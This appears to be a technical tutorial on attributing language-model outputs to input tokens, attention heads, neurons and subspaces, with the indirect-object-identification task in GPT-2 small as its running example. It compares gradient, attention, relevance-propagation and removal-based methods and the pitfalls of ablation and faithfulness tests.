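# Token-level, component-level and subspace-level attribution in language models

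## What does an attribution say, and how is it tested?

An attribution divides responsibility for one output of a language model among a chosen set of units, such as the words of the input. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. Suppose it continues a sentence with "Mary". An attribution gives each unit a number, called an attribution score, which is positive if the unit made "Mary" more likely, negative if it made "Mary" less likely, and close to zero if it had little effect. Researchers use these scores to find the cause of a wrong or biased answer and to choose which part of a network to edit.

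The units can also be parts of the network or patterns in its internal vectors. Separate research communities developed the methods for each kind of unit and use different vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods share one form. Given a model f and an input x, an attribution function g assigns every unit a score for the output f(x), and the methods differ mainly in their choice of unit. Zhang and colleagues cover input features, internal components and also training examples, which concern a different question, how the model came to be as it is. They leave the definition of a component open, allowing anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, so directions and subspaces of internal vectors fit the same form.

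An attribution score always refers to a stated output. Explaining why the model predicted "Mary" is different from explaining why it predicted "Mary" rather than "John". The word "gave" could matter a good deal to the first explanation, since it calls for a recipient, and very little to the second.

### One prompt through a Transformer

Much of this research uses a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, because John is giving the apple. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model ranked the right name above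 the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

GPT-2 small is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector to which every layer adds its output.

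There are twelve layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. At position $i$, a head calculates a weight $a_{i,j}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to 1. It then adds this vector to the residual stream at $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

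Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, after a rescaling step, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights. At the final "to" of the IOI prompts, three late heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and so copy it to that position, where the model predicts the next word.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time and has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function to get a number, its activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Heads, MLP blocks and MLP neurons are the model's components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons.

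No component overwrites the residual stream. Each one adds to it, so the final vector at the last "to" is a plain sum of the embedding and everything that the heads and MLP blocks wrote there. The last step, the unembedding, takes the dot product of that vector with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, the scores of the possible next tokens before the model turns scores into probabilities. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the consequence. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, each logit is itself a sum with one term per component:

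$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) = x \cdot u + \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot u + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m \cdot u$$

Here $x$ is the embedding at the last position, each $h$ or $m$ is the vector that one head or MLP block wrote there, and $u$ is the unembedding vector of "Mary". Before the unembedding, the model divides the whole stream by a measure of its size, and this divisor depends on all the components. The terms therefore add up exactly only if we hold the divisor at its value from the actual run.

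Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits have no absolute scale. IOI studies therefore usually explain a logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". This difference averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend the logit difference because a score based on probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

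### Tokens, components and subspaces

Token-level attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the output. For the IOI sentence, the scores would show how much "Mary" and the second "John" mattered, and whether "store" mattered at all. Any reader can see these units, but the scores don't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer.

Component-level attribution is used to find which parts of the network produced the output. Some heads write the name at the last position, and others pass on the information that John occurs twice. A score for each head or neuron can locate these functions, but it doesn't necessarily show what information the component handled.

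Subspace-level attribution aims to identify the information that led to the answer. A direction is one line through the space of 768-number vectors, and a subspace is the span of one or more directions. Wang and colleagues found that a single group of heads transmits both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. A head's score combines these two facts, but scores for directions can separate them if each fact lies along its own direction in the head's output. A neuron is both a component and a direction, because it is one fixed axis in the MLP block's internal space. The architecture supplies the neurons, but researchers have to find other directions.

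### Contribution and causal effect

An attribution score can measure a unit's contribution or its causal effect. The contribution is the unit's share of the output in the calculation the model performed. The causal effect is the change in the output when someone removes or replaces the unit and runs the model again. The terms in the logit sum above are contributions. They would equal the causal effects if no other unit reacted to a removal and everything downstream were linear.

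A part's contribution can differ from its causal effect. Suppose two parts, A and B, each send the value 1 to a later step, which outputs their total but never more than 1. With both parts present, the total is 2 and the output is 1. Each part supplied half of the total, so each has a contribution of ½. Removing only A lowers the total to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so A's causal effect is zero, and by symmetry so is B's. The contributions are additive, meaning that they sum to the quantity they explain, which here is the output of 1. The two causal effects sum to zero, even though removing both parts lowers the output to 0.

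Something close to this happens on the IOI task. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy the right name to the last position, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had played little part before took over the copying. In a similar experiment, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation*) found that removing the three heads changed the logit difference by 0.28 from an original 2.57. When they also removed the eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Removing heads one at a time therefore underestimates both the main heads, because the backups compensate for their loss, and the backups, because they do little while the main heads are intact. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) concludes more generally that such self-repair undermines attempts to infer a component's importance from the result of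 ablating it.

Measuring contributions does not solve the problem of backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that is irrelevant to the task, so no score computed for one unit at a time in the intact model can distinguish the two. To tell them apart, one has to remove the main heads and measure again.

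The right quantity depends on the purpose. A contribution suits explaining how the model arrived at a particular answer. Someone who plans to delete a head needs to know its causal effect, including how the rest of the network responds.

### Three ways to calculate a score

Some methods split up the calculation by taking one ordinary run and tracing each intermediate value back to its sources. Additions and matrix multiplications divide cleanly among their terms, but the nonlinear steps need a rule, such as holding the attention weights at their actual values and dividing each neuron's output among the sources of its input. The scores then sum to the logit by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this property completeness, in the form $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$, where $\phi_i$ is the score of unit $i$ and $x'$ is a baseline input. It also points out that the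 equation is a trivial test for a method built to satisfy it. The total can be correct even when the division is wrong, and two sensible rules for the nonlinear steps can give different shares.

Gradients approximate causal effects with less computation. A unit's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the unit's value changes. Multiplying it by how much a replacement would change that value predicts the replacement's effect on the output. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units, which matters when there are tens of thousands of neurons. But the prediction assumes that the rate stays constant, so it fails where the rate changes. In the toy example, the output is flat around a total of 2, so both gradients are zero.

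The third way is to change a unit, run the model again and record what happens. This intervention measures a causal effect directly, but it takes at least one run per unit. An experimenter can remove a unit from a normal run, or start from a run on a corrupted prompt and restore one unit to its normal value. Because single removals miss interactions between units, some researchers instead remove many random sets of units, fit a linear model that predicts the results, and use its coefficients as scores.

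The table applies these ideas to part A in two versions of the toy example. In the first version, the output is the total capped at 1, so either part is enough. In the second, the output is the total minus 1, with a minimum of 0, so both parts are needed.

| Score for part A | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | ½ | ½ |
| Gradient times value | 0 | 1 |
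| Fall in output on removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output on restoring A alone, with B absent | 1 | 0 |

Removal and restoration can distinguish the two versions, which shares of the total cannot do, and they give opposite results for the same part. Restoration tests whether a unit is sufficient, and a unit can be sufficient without being necessary when another route leads to the same output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find that published claims often blur such differences. Of the 186 claims they examined in 50 interpretability papers, roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. A successful intervention is evidence that this change to this unit shifted the output on the tested prompts, but calling the unit "the" mechanism also requires ruling out the alternatives.

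### The deletion test

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model does when someone removes or keeps the scored units. The usual test has two halves. For comprehensiveness, the experimenter removes the units with the highest scores and measures how far the answer's probability falls. For sufficiency, the experimenter keeps only those units and removes the rest. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply both to tokens, on IOI prompts among others, and measure the relative change in probability:

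$$\text{relative change} = \frac{|p_{\text{full}} - p_K|}{p_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the answer's probability on the full prompt, and $p_K$ is its probability after the experimenter removes the top K% of tokens (for comprehensiveness) or keeps only those tokens (for sufficiency). Suppose "Mary" starts with a probability of 0.50. If removing the top 20% of tokens lowers it to 0.05, comprehensiveness is 0.90. If keeping only those tokens gives 0.40, sufficiency is 0.20. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because both numbers measure a loss. But because the formula takes an absolute value, a removal that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 also gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90.

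The same test works for components. Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads of their proposed IOI circuit, disabled the other heads and retained 87% of the logit difference. A good result like this does not show that the list of units is complete. In the version of the toy example where either part is enough, keeping A alone preserves the full output, so an attribution that overlooked B would pass. Removing A exposes the omission, because the output stays the same. The test should therefore both keep and remove the listed units, and the removals should cover growing sets of units as well as single ones.

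Comparing methods is also difficult because the same test may remove different amounts of information from each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can happen when the methods' scores have different distributions, and that the metrics may then penalise some methods unfairly. It corrects for the expected loss before comparing them.

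### What takes the place of a removed unit

Ablation means removing a unit's influence. Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass* that a Transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to replace that output with some other value. The common choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output on another prompt.

Zero is often not a neutral replacement for a component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the average removes only the variation. Later layers may depend on the average as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their noisy results with zeros. The size of the problem varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*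 (2025) compared the drops in accuracy under the two kinds of ablation. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, among them Llama and Mistral, whose average activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, whose average activations often are not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. Researchers have also done most of the IOI work on the GPT-2 family.

Using an average requires choosing which prompts to average over. All IOI prompts contain a repeated name, so an average over them would preserve the information about repetition that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, which removes the repetition and keeps the grammar.

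The third option is a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in one respect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", a normal sentence with the opposite answer. A component's output on that sentence is a value the model produces, and the resulting score isolates what depends on the changed word. The score doesn't test what the two prompts share, so a component that detects the need for a name at this point would score near zero. Counterfactual prompts also take skill to write, and a suitable pair may not exist for general behaviour, as opposed to well-defined tasks like IOI.

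*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why these choices lead to different scores. A replacement value is meant to delete information about the prompt, but it can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Later layers then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so any damage beyond this minimum, whether from zeros, averages or randomly drawn values, must come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did, so most of the damage measured by the two standard ablations came from spoofing. The choice of value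 also changed which components ranked as most important. Rankings by zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with rankings by counterfactual prompt, compared with 0.825 for the average and 0.907 for the best constant.

The choice of replacement value matters even more when the experimenter keeps a few units and replaces everything else. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small design and located the components behind its individual predictions. Replacing those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for averages and 75% for values from other inputs. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively. Zeros inflate the result because many of the terms that contribute to the predicted token's logit lower it. In the median of Oskin's 18 models, these opposing terms added up to seven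 times the net support. Zeroing the rest of the network removes them, which can raise the token's logit above its value in the intact model. Sufficiency figures obtained with zeros are therefore not comparable with those obtained with averages.

### Unnatural inputs and unnatural states

Token deletion creates a similar problem. If an experimenter keeps only the top 20% of the tokens in the IOI prompt, the model may have to continue "Mary John John". If the probability of "Mary" then falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the fact that the input is no longer English. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many experimenters put a filler token in each gap to keep the length stable, although a row of fillers may be just as unlike the model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition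 of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and requires the interventions to produce states that the model's training covered. For masked tokens, this means that the model must have been trained on masked text, and most models that researchers study were not.

Adding random noise is another way to corrupt a prompt, and Zhang and Nanda compared it with swapping words. On IOI, they either added strong noise to the embedding of the second "John" or replaced the word with "Mary". Different sets of heads appeared important in the two conditions. Under noise, one head that helps detect the repeated name appeared to harm the answer. Its normal attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism under study. On factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, the peak of importance in the middle layers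 was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because it leaves the model with a normal prompt.

Even a patch that combines parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, a patch could combine the horizontal coordinate of the state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of the state at the top. The resulting point lies at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on directions and subspaces produced unnatural states in practice.

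Some departures from normal activations are harmless because they lie in directions that do not affect later layers. Others activate a pathway that the model does not use on real text. If that pathway produces the output the researcher expected, the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such cases are hard to catch because there is no independent record, in a real network, of which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

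## Which input tokens drove the output?

A token score compares the output on the original prompt with the output when one token is removed or replaced with a neutral one. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.5 on an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, and a method gives the first "Mary" a score of 2. If the score is a contribution, the method attributes 2 of the 3.5 to this token, whereas if it is a causal effect, the logit difference falls by 2 when the token is removed or replaced. The score applies only to this prompt and this choice of replacement.

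The score doesn't show the route from the token to the output. The second "John" could affect the answer because a head at the last position attended to it directly, or because earlier heads detected the repetition and passed that information on, and both routes can produce the same score. The score also doesn't show which property of the token mattered, such as the name itself or its position.

Influence also differs from support (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*). A sentence in a document may support an answer well enough for a reader to cite it, yet have no influence if the model would have given the same answer from memory. The methods below estimate influence.

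### Gradients and integrated gradients

The cheapest of the gradient methods is input times gradient. For token $i$ with embedding $x_i$, the score is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

where $F$ is the logit or logit difference. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores of all tokens. In a linear model without a constant term the scores sum to the output exactly. In a deep network they describe only the slope at the actual input, which can be zero even when the token mattered, as in the earlier toy example where the output had levelled off. The slope can also change erratically between nearby inputs, which makes the scores noisy.

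Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope over a path instead. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as all-zero embeddings, to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The formula gives a score to each number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of these. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all tokens sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so the method is complete. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path approximates the integral, and each point needs its own gradient.

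Suppose two tokens have embeddings that are single numbers, both equal to 1, and the baseline is 0. The output is their sum, capped at 1. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, both tokens have the value $\alpha$ and the sum is $2\alpha$. The output's slope with respect to each token is therefore 1 until $\alpha = ½$ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Each token's score is $1 \times ½ = ½$, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

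Now let the output be the total minus 1, with a minimum of 0, so that both tokens are necessary. The slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each token again scores ½. Integrated gradients solves the problem of flat regions, but it gives the same scores whether either token alone would have been enough or the model needed both.

The choice of path also affects the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Along the straight path, the first input is always the smaller one, so it gets the whole score of 1 and the second gets nothing. The Shapley value, an older rule from economics, instead adds the inputs one at a time and averages each one's effect over all possible orders. It gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues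 call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". They defend the straight path as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

For text, most points on the path do not match the embedding of any word. The gradient at such a point can therefore reflect how the model handles input that was not in its training data. Deleting words causes the same problem.

### Attention weights and rollout

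Attention heads assign a weight to every earlier position, and reading these weights takes almost no extra compute. A simple token score is the average weight a token receives across all heads and layers. But the weight is only one factor in the term $a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$ that a head writes, so even a weight of 0.9 has little effect if $x_j W_{OV}$ is close to zero. Attention weights are also the same whether we are explaining "Mary" or "John", and they are never negative, so they cannot show that a token counted against the answer.

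Attention weights are also harder to interpret after the first layer, because the residual stream at each position then contains information from other positions. A head that attends to the position of "gave" may be retrieving information about "John". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights track the importance of input words in a six-layer Transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, around −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

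Their remedy, attention rollout, traces attention back through the layers to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix $W_l$, and then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, because the residual stream also carries each position's own content forward. Multiplying the layers together adds up all paths from a token to a final position:

$$A_l = ½ W_l + ½ I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l \tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

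In the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation to 0.71. In a small pretrained sentiment classifier, it raised the correlation with gradients only slightly, from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13.

Abnar and Zuidema worked with models in which every position can attend to every other, and they warn that rollout will favour early tokens in models like GPT-2, where a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose, for example, that an input has two tokens, and in every layer the second position puts a weight of 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on itself. After mixing in the identity, these weights become 0.4 and 0.6. The first position can attend only to itself, so it keeps any share it receives. The second token keeps 0.6 of its share per layer, which leaves 0.36 after two layers and 0.002 after twelve. Rollout would then credit the first token with 99.8% of the result,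 even though each layer gave more weight to the second.

Averaging over heads loses a different kind of information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, a match report and asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the answer, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

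### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and divides it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the tokens. The amount assigned to a unit is its relevance. For a linear step $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs add 6 and −2 to a total of 4, and the total has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2. A neuron's activation function has one input and one output, so the relevance passes through unchanged. Ideally, the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

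Relevance is harder to divide in attention, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the vectors it moves, and both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half of each product's relevance to the weight and half to the vector. This equal split is the Shapley value for a product that is zero unless both factors are present. The weight's half then passes back through the softmax, the function that makes attention weights sum to 1, to the tokens that determined where the head attended. CP-LRP, an earlier version by Ali and colleagues, treats the weights as constants, so no relevance passes back through the softmax. If the second "John" affects the answer mainly by steering later heads towards "Mary", CP-LRP will give it too little relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adds that early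 implementations also skipped the MLP blocks.

AttnLRP does not conserve relevance exactly at the softmax. When all $N$ inputs are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each, and AttnLRP assigns part of the relevance to this constant, which does not come from any input. At the normalisation step, AttnLRP conserves relevance by holding the divisor fixed at its actual value, because treating this step like the softmax would lose about 99% of the relevance.

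Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2-7b. They replaced tokens with a baseline value, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area means the scores better separated important tokens from unimportant ones. They included a version of rollout that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and keeps only positive products, which ties the weights to a particular output.

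| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |

Plain rollout did worse than random scores, which fits the warning about models that attend only backwards. Input times gradient was barely better than random. Integrated gradients was less consistent across models. Achtibat and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring token lay inside the annotated answer to a reading-comprehension question. With integrated gradients, it did 68% of the time for Mixtral 8x7b but only 10% for Flan-T5-XL. With AttnLRP, the rates were 96% and 94%. The annotation marks where a person would look, but the model may have used other words.

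Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different scores to the inputs of two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is a defect for someone who wants to know only how outputs depend on inputs. It matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network arrived at its answer, since differences in how the networks compute the function are then relevant.

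### Removing tokens and fitting a model

Removing one token or sentence at a time takes one forward pass for each removal, while AttnLRP takes roughly two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of prompt length. Removing them one at a time also misses redundancy, because when a document states the same fact twice, removing one statement leaves the other in place.

*ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences instead. It proceeds as follows:

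1. Choose a random subset of the sentences to keep.
2. Run the model on the shortened text and record the probability of the original answer, on a logit scale.
3. Repeat with other subsets, and fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

In one example with 98 sentences, *ContextCite* needed only 32 runs. It uses the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, because ordinary regression could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 results. The lasso works when only a handful of sentences matter, which *ContextCite* found to be common.

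The two-token example has four subsets to run. When either token is enough, the output is 1 except when both are missing. It averages 1 with the first token present and ½ without it, so the fitted coefficient is ½. When both tokens are necessary, the averages are ½ and 0, and the coefficient is again ½. Random removal detects a redundant token that single removal would score as zero, but like integrated gradients, it doesn't distinguish between either token being enough and both being necessary. A fitted model with a term for the pair could recover that distinction from the individual runs.

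Other shortcuts reduce the compute needed for each removal. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model to discard sentences that seem unlikely to matter before the large model tests the rest. Keeping fewer sentences or using an even smaller model for the first step makes the method faster but less faithful.

### AT2: learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combine the low cost of attention with the evidence from removals. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives every head a learned coefficient in place of the equal weight it has in an average. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, is

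$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\ \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_{l,h}\, a_{l,h}(s)$$

where $a_{l,h}(s)$ is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random removals in each, with every token having an even chance of removal. They removed a token by masking it from all heads in all layers. They then adjusted the coefficients until the sums of scores correlated as closely as possible with the measured changes in the answer's probability. The coefficients belong to the model and stay fixed for new prompts.

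The AT2 paper tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. It also tested the method on a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, tracing the model's answers to its own written reasoning. Each dataset supplied 400 examples. One measure was how much the answer's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other was the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across random removals, which tests all the scores rather than only the highest.

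AT2 performed about as well as linear models fitted separately to each example using many removals, and consistently better than gradients or average attention. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked on sentences.

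Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the attention weights have to be recalculated. Fitting a separate model for each answer takes at least 32 passes to reach similar accuracy, so training uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard irrelevant passages before asking the model again. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages hidden among distractors, this improved the answers more than pruning based on 32 removals per question.

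This evidence supports AT2 as a predictor of the effect of masking tokens. Both the training and the tests used masking, so the results don't show how well the scores predict the effect of swapping one word for another. The coefficients also don't measure what each head contributed. A head can have a high coefficient because it tends to attend to important tokens, even if other heads carry those tokens' content to the output.

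### Long answers

Most of these methods explain one predicted token or short span at a time. In a long answer, a prompt sentence may affect that token or span indirectly, through text the model has already written. Suppose that in the prompt Ann has three apples and Ben gives her four more, and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7" before its final sentence. If an experimenter removes the sentence about Ann's three apples but keeps the model's sum, the final sentence may hardly change, because the model can still use the sum. A direct score for the removed sentence would then be low, even though the sum depends on it.

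The usual approach scores each part of the answer against everything before it, discards the scores of the generated text, and adds up what remains for the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, keep the discarded scores. Their framework, CAGE, accepts scores from any existing method and builds a graph in which each generated sentence has links from the sentences before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the links into each generated sentence sum to 1. With these numbers in a matrix $A$, the total influence along all paths is

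$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term contains direct influence, the second contains influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

In the apple example, suppose the model's sum depends 0.5 on each of the two facts, and the final sentence depends 0.8 on the sum and 0.2 on the question. Direct scoring credits only the question. CAGE gives each fact $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the question 0.2.

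Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five scoring methods in four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was within 50% of an equal split. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and up to 134%. However, the measure favours methods that spread credit evenly, and the necessary sentences may not have influenced the output equally.

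Deletion tests are stronger evidence because they measure the model's behaviour. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the output's probability fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 16% on arithmetic and 11% on two other tasks. The gains depended heavily on the underlying method. For Qwen 3 8B on multi-step questions, CAGE improved the result of a method that scores sentences by removing them one at a time from 0.305 to 0.230 (lower is better). On a task of listing facts from the prompt, it improved the result of a method based on changes in the whole next-word distribution only from 0.185 to 0.184.

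The rescaling makes the links into every sentence sum to 1, so CAGE always traces the whole answer back to the prompt. If the model answered mostly from memory and every prompt sentence had a tiny effect, CAGE would enlarge those effects until they accounted for the whole answer. But without the rescaling, the values can grow out of control as they pass through the graph. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, because they can otherwise cancel the credit of important prompt sentences. In a smaller test, dropping only the rescaling weakened the gains for single-sentence removal but made almost no difference for scores that combined attention with integrated gradients.

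### What complete and linear scores cannot predict

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large family of methods cannot guarantee that a token's score predicts even the direction in which the output will change, though people often read scores this way. For example, if "Mary" has a high positive score, strengthening that token may not raise the output, and weakening it may not lower it.

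Their theorem assumes that the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change from the baseline output. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients satisfies both, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. The theorem also assumes that the models come from a class rich enough to include functions with many bends, a condition neural networks easily meet.

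The theorem is about local counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output would respond if one feature moved a little from its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over the class of models, no rule that uses only the scores can predict whether the output would rise better than random guessing. However often a rule correctly recognises a rising output, there are models for which it reports a rise at least as often when the output would not rise.

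An example with one feature shows why. If the baseline is 0, the input is 1 and the model is $f(x) = x$, completeness requires a score of 1, and a small increase in $x$ raises the output. Now suppose we add a second function that is zero up to $x = 0.8$, climbs to 0.3 at $x = 0.9$, and then falls with slope $-3$, crossing zero at $x = 1$. This function is zero at both the baseline and the input, so its score is zero, and by linearity the combined model still has a score of 1. But the slope at the input is now $1 - 3 = -2$, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the output even though the score is unchanged.

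The natural way to change text is to swap a word rather than slightly shift its embedding, but a similar gap remains. Integrated gradients compares "Mary" with a baseline along the straight line between their embeddings. The embedding of "Paul" generally lies off that line, so the score doesn't constrain how the model responds to "Paul".

The theorem shows that bad cases exist in the class, but not how often a trained language model is one of them. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues used tables and images, so they don't settle the rate for text. The theorem also doesn't make the scores wrong as a division of the total. It allows exceptions for linear models, and for plain gradients when the change is small enough. AttnLRP falls outside the premises because it is not exactly complete, but that is no evidence that it predicts better. Another option is to run the model repeatedly on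 the changed input, as removal methods do for the particular change they test.

Another solution is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It also proves that group scores can succeed in such cases. In the two-token example, a score for the pair could reflect that removing both tokens lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing either one alone leaves it unchanged.

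## Which attention heads and neurons produced the output?

Component scores partly explain how the model got from the prompt to the answer, which token scores do not. A component score measures how much one attention head, MLP block or neuron supported an output, either as a contribution or as a causal effect.

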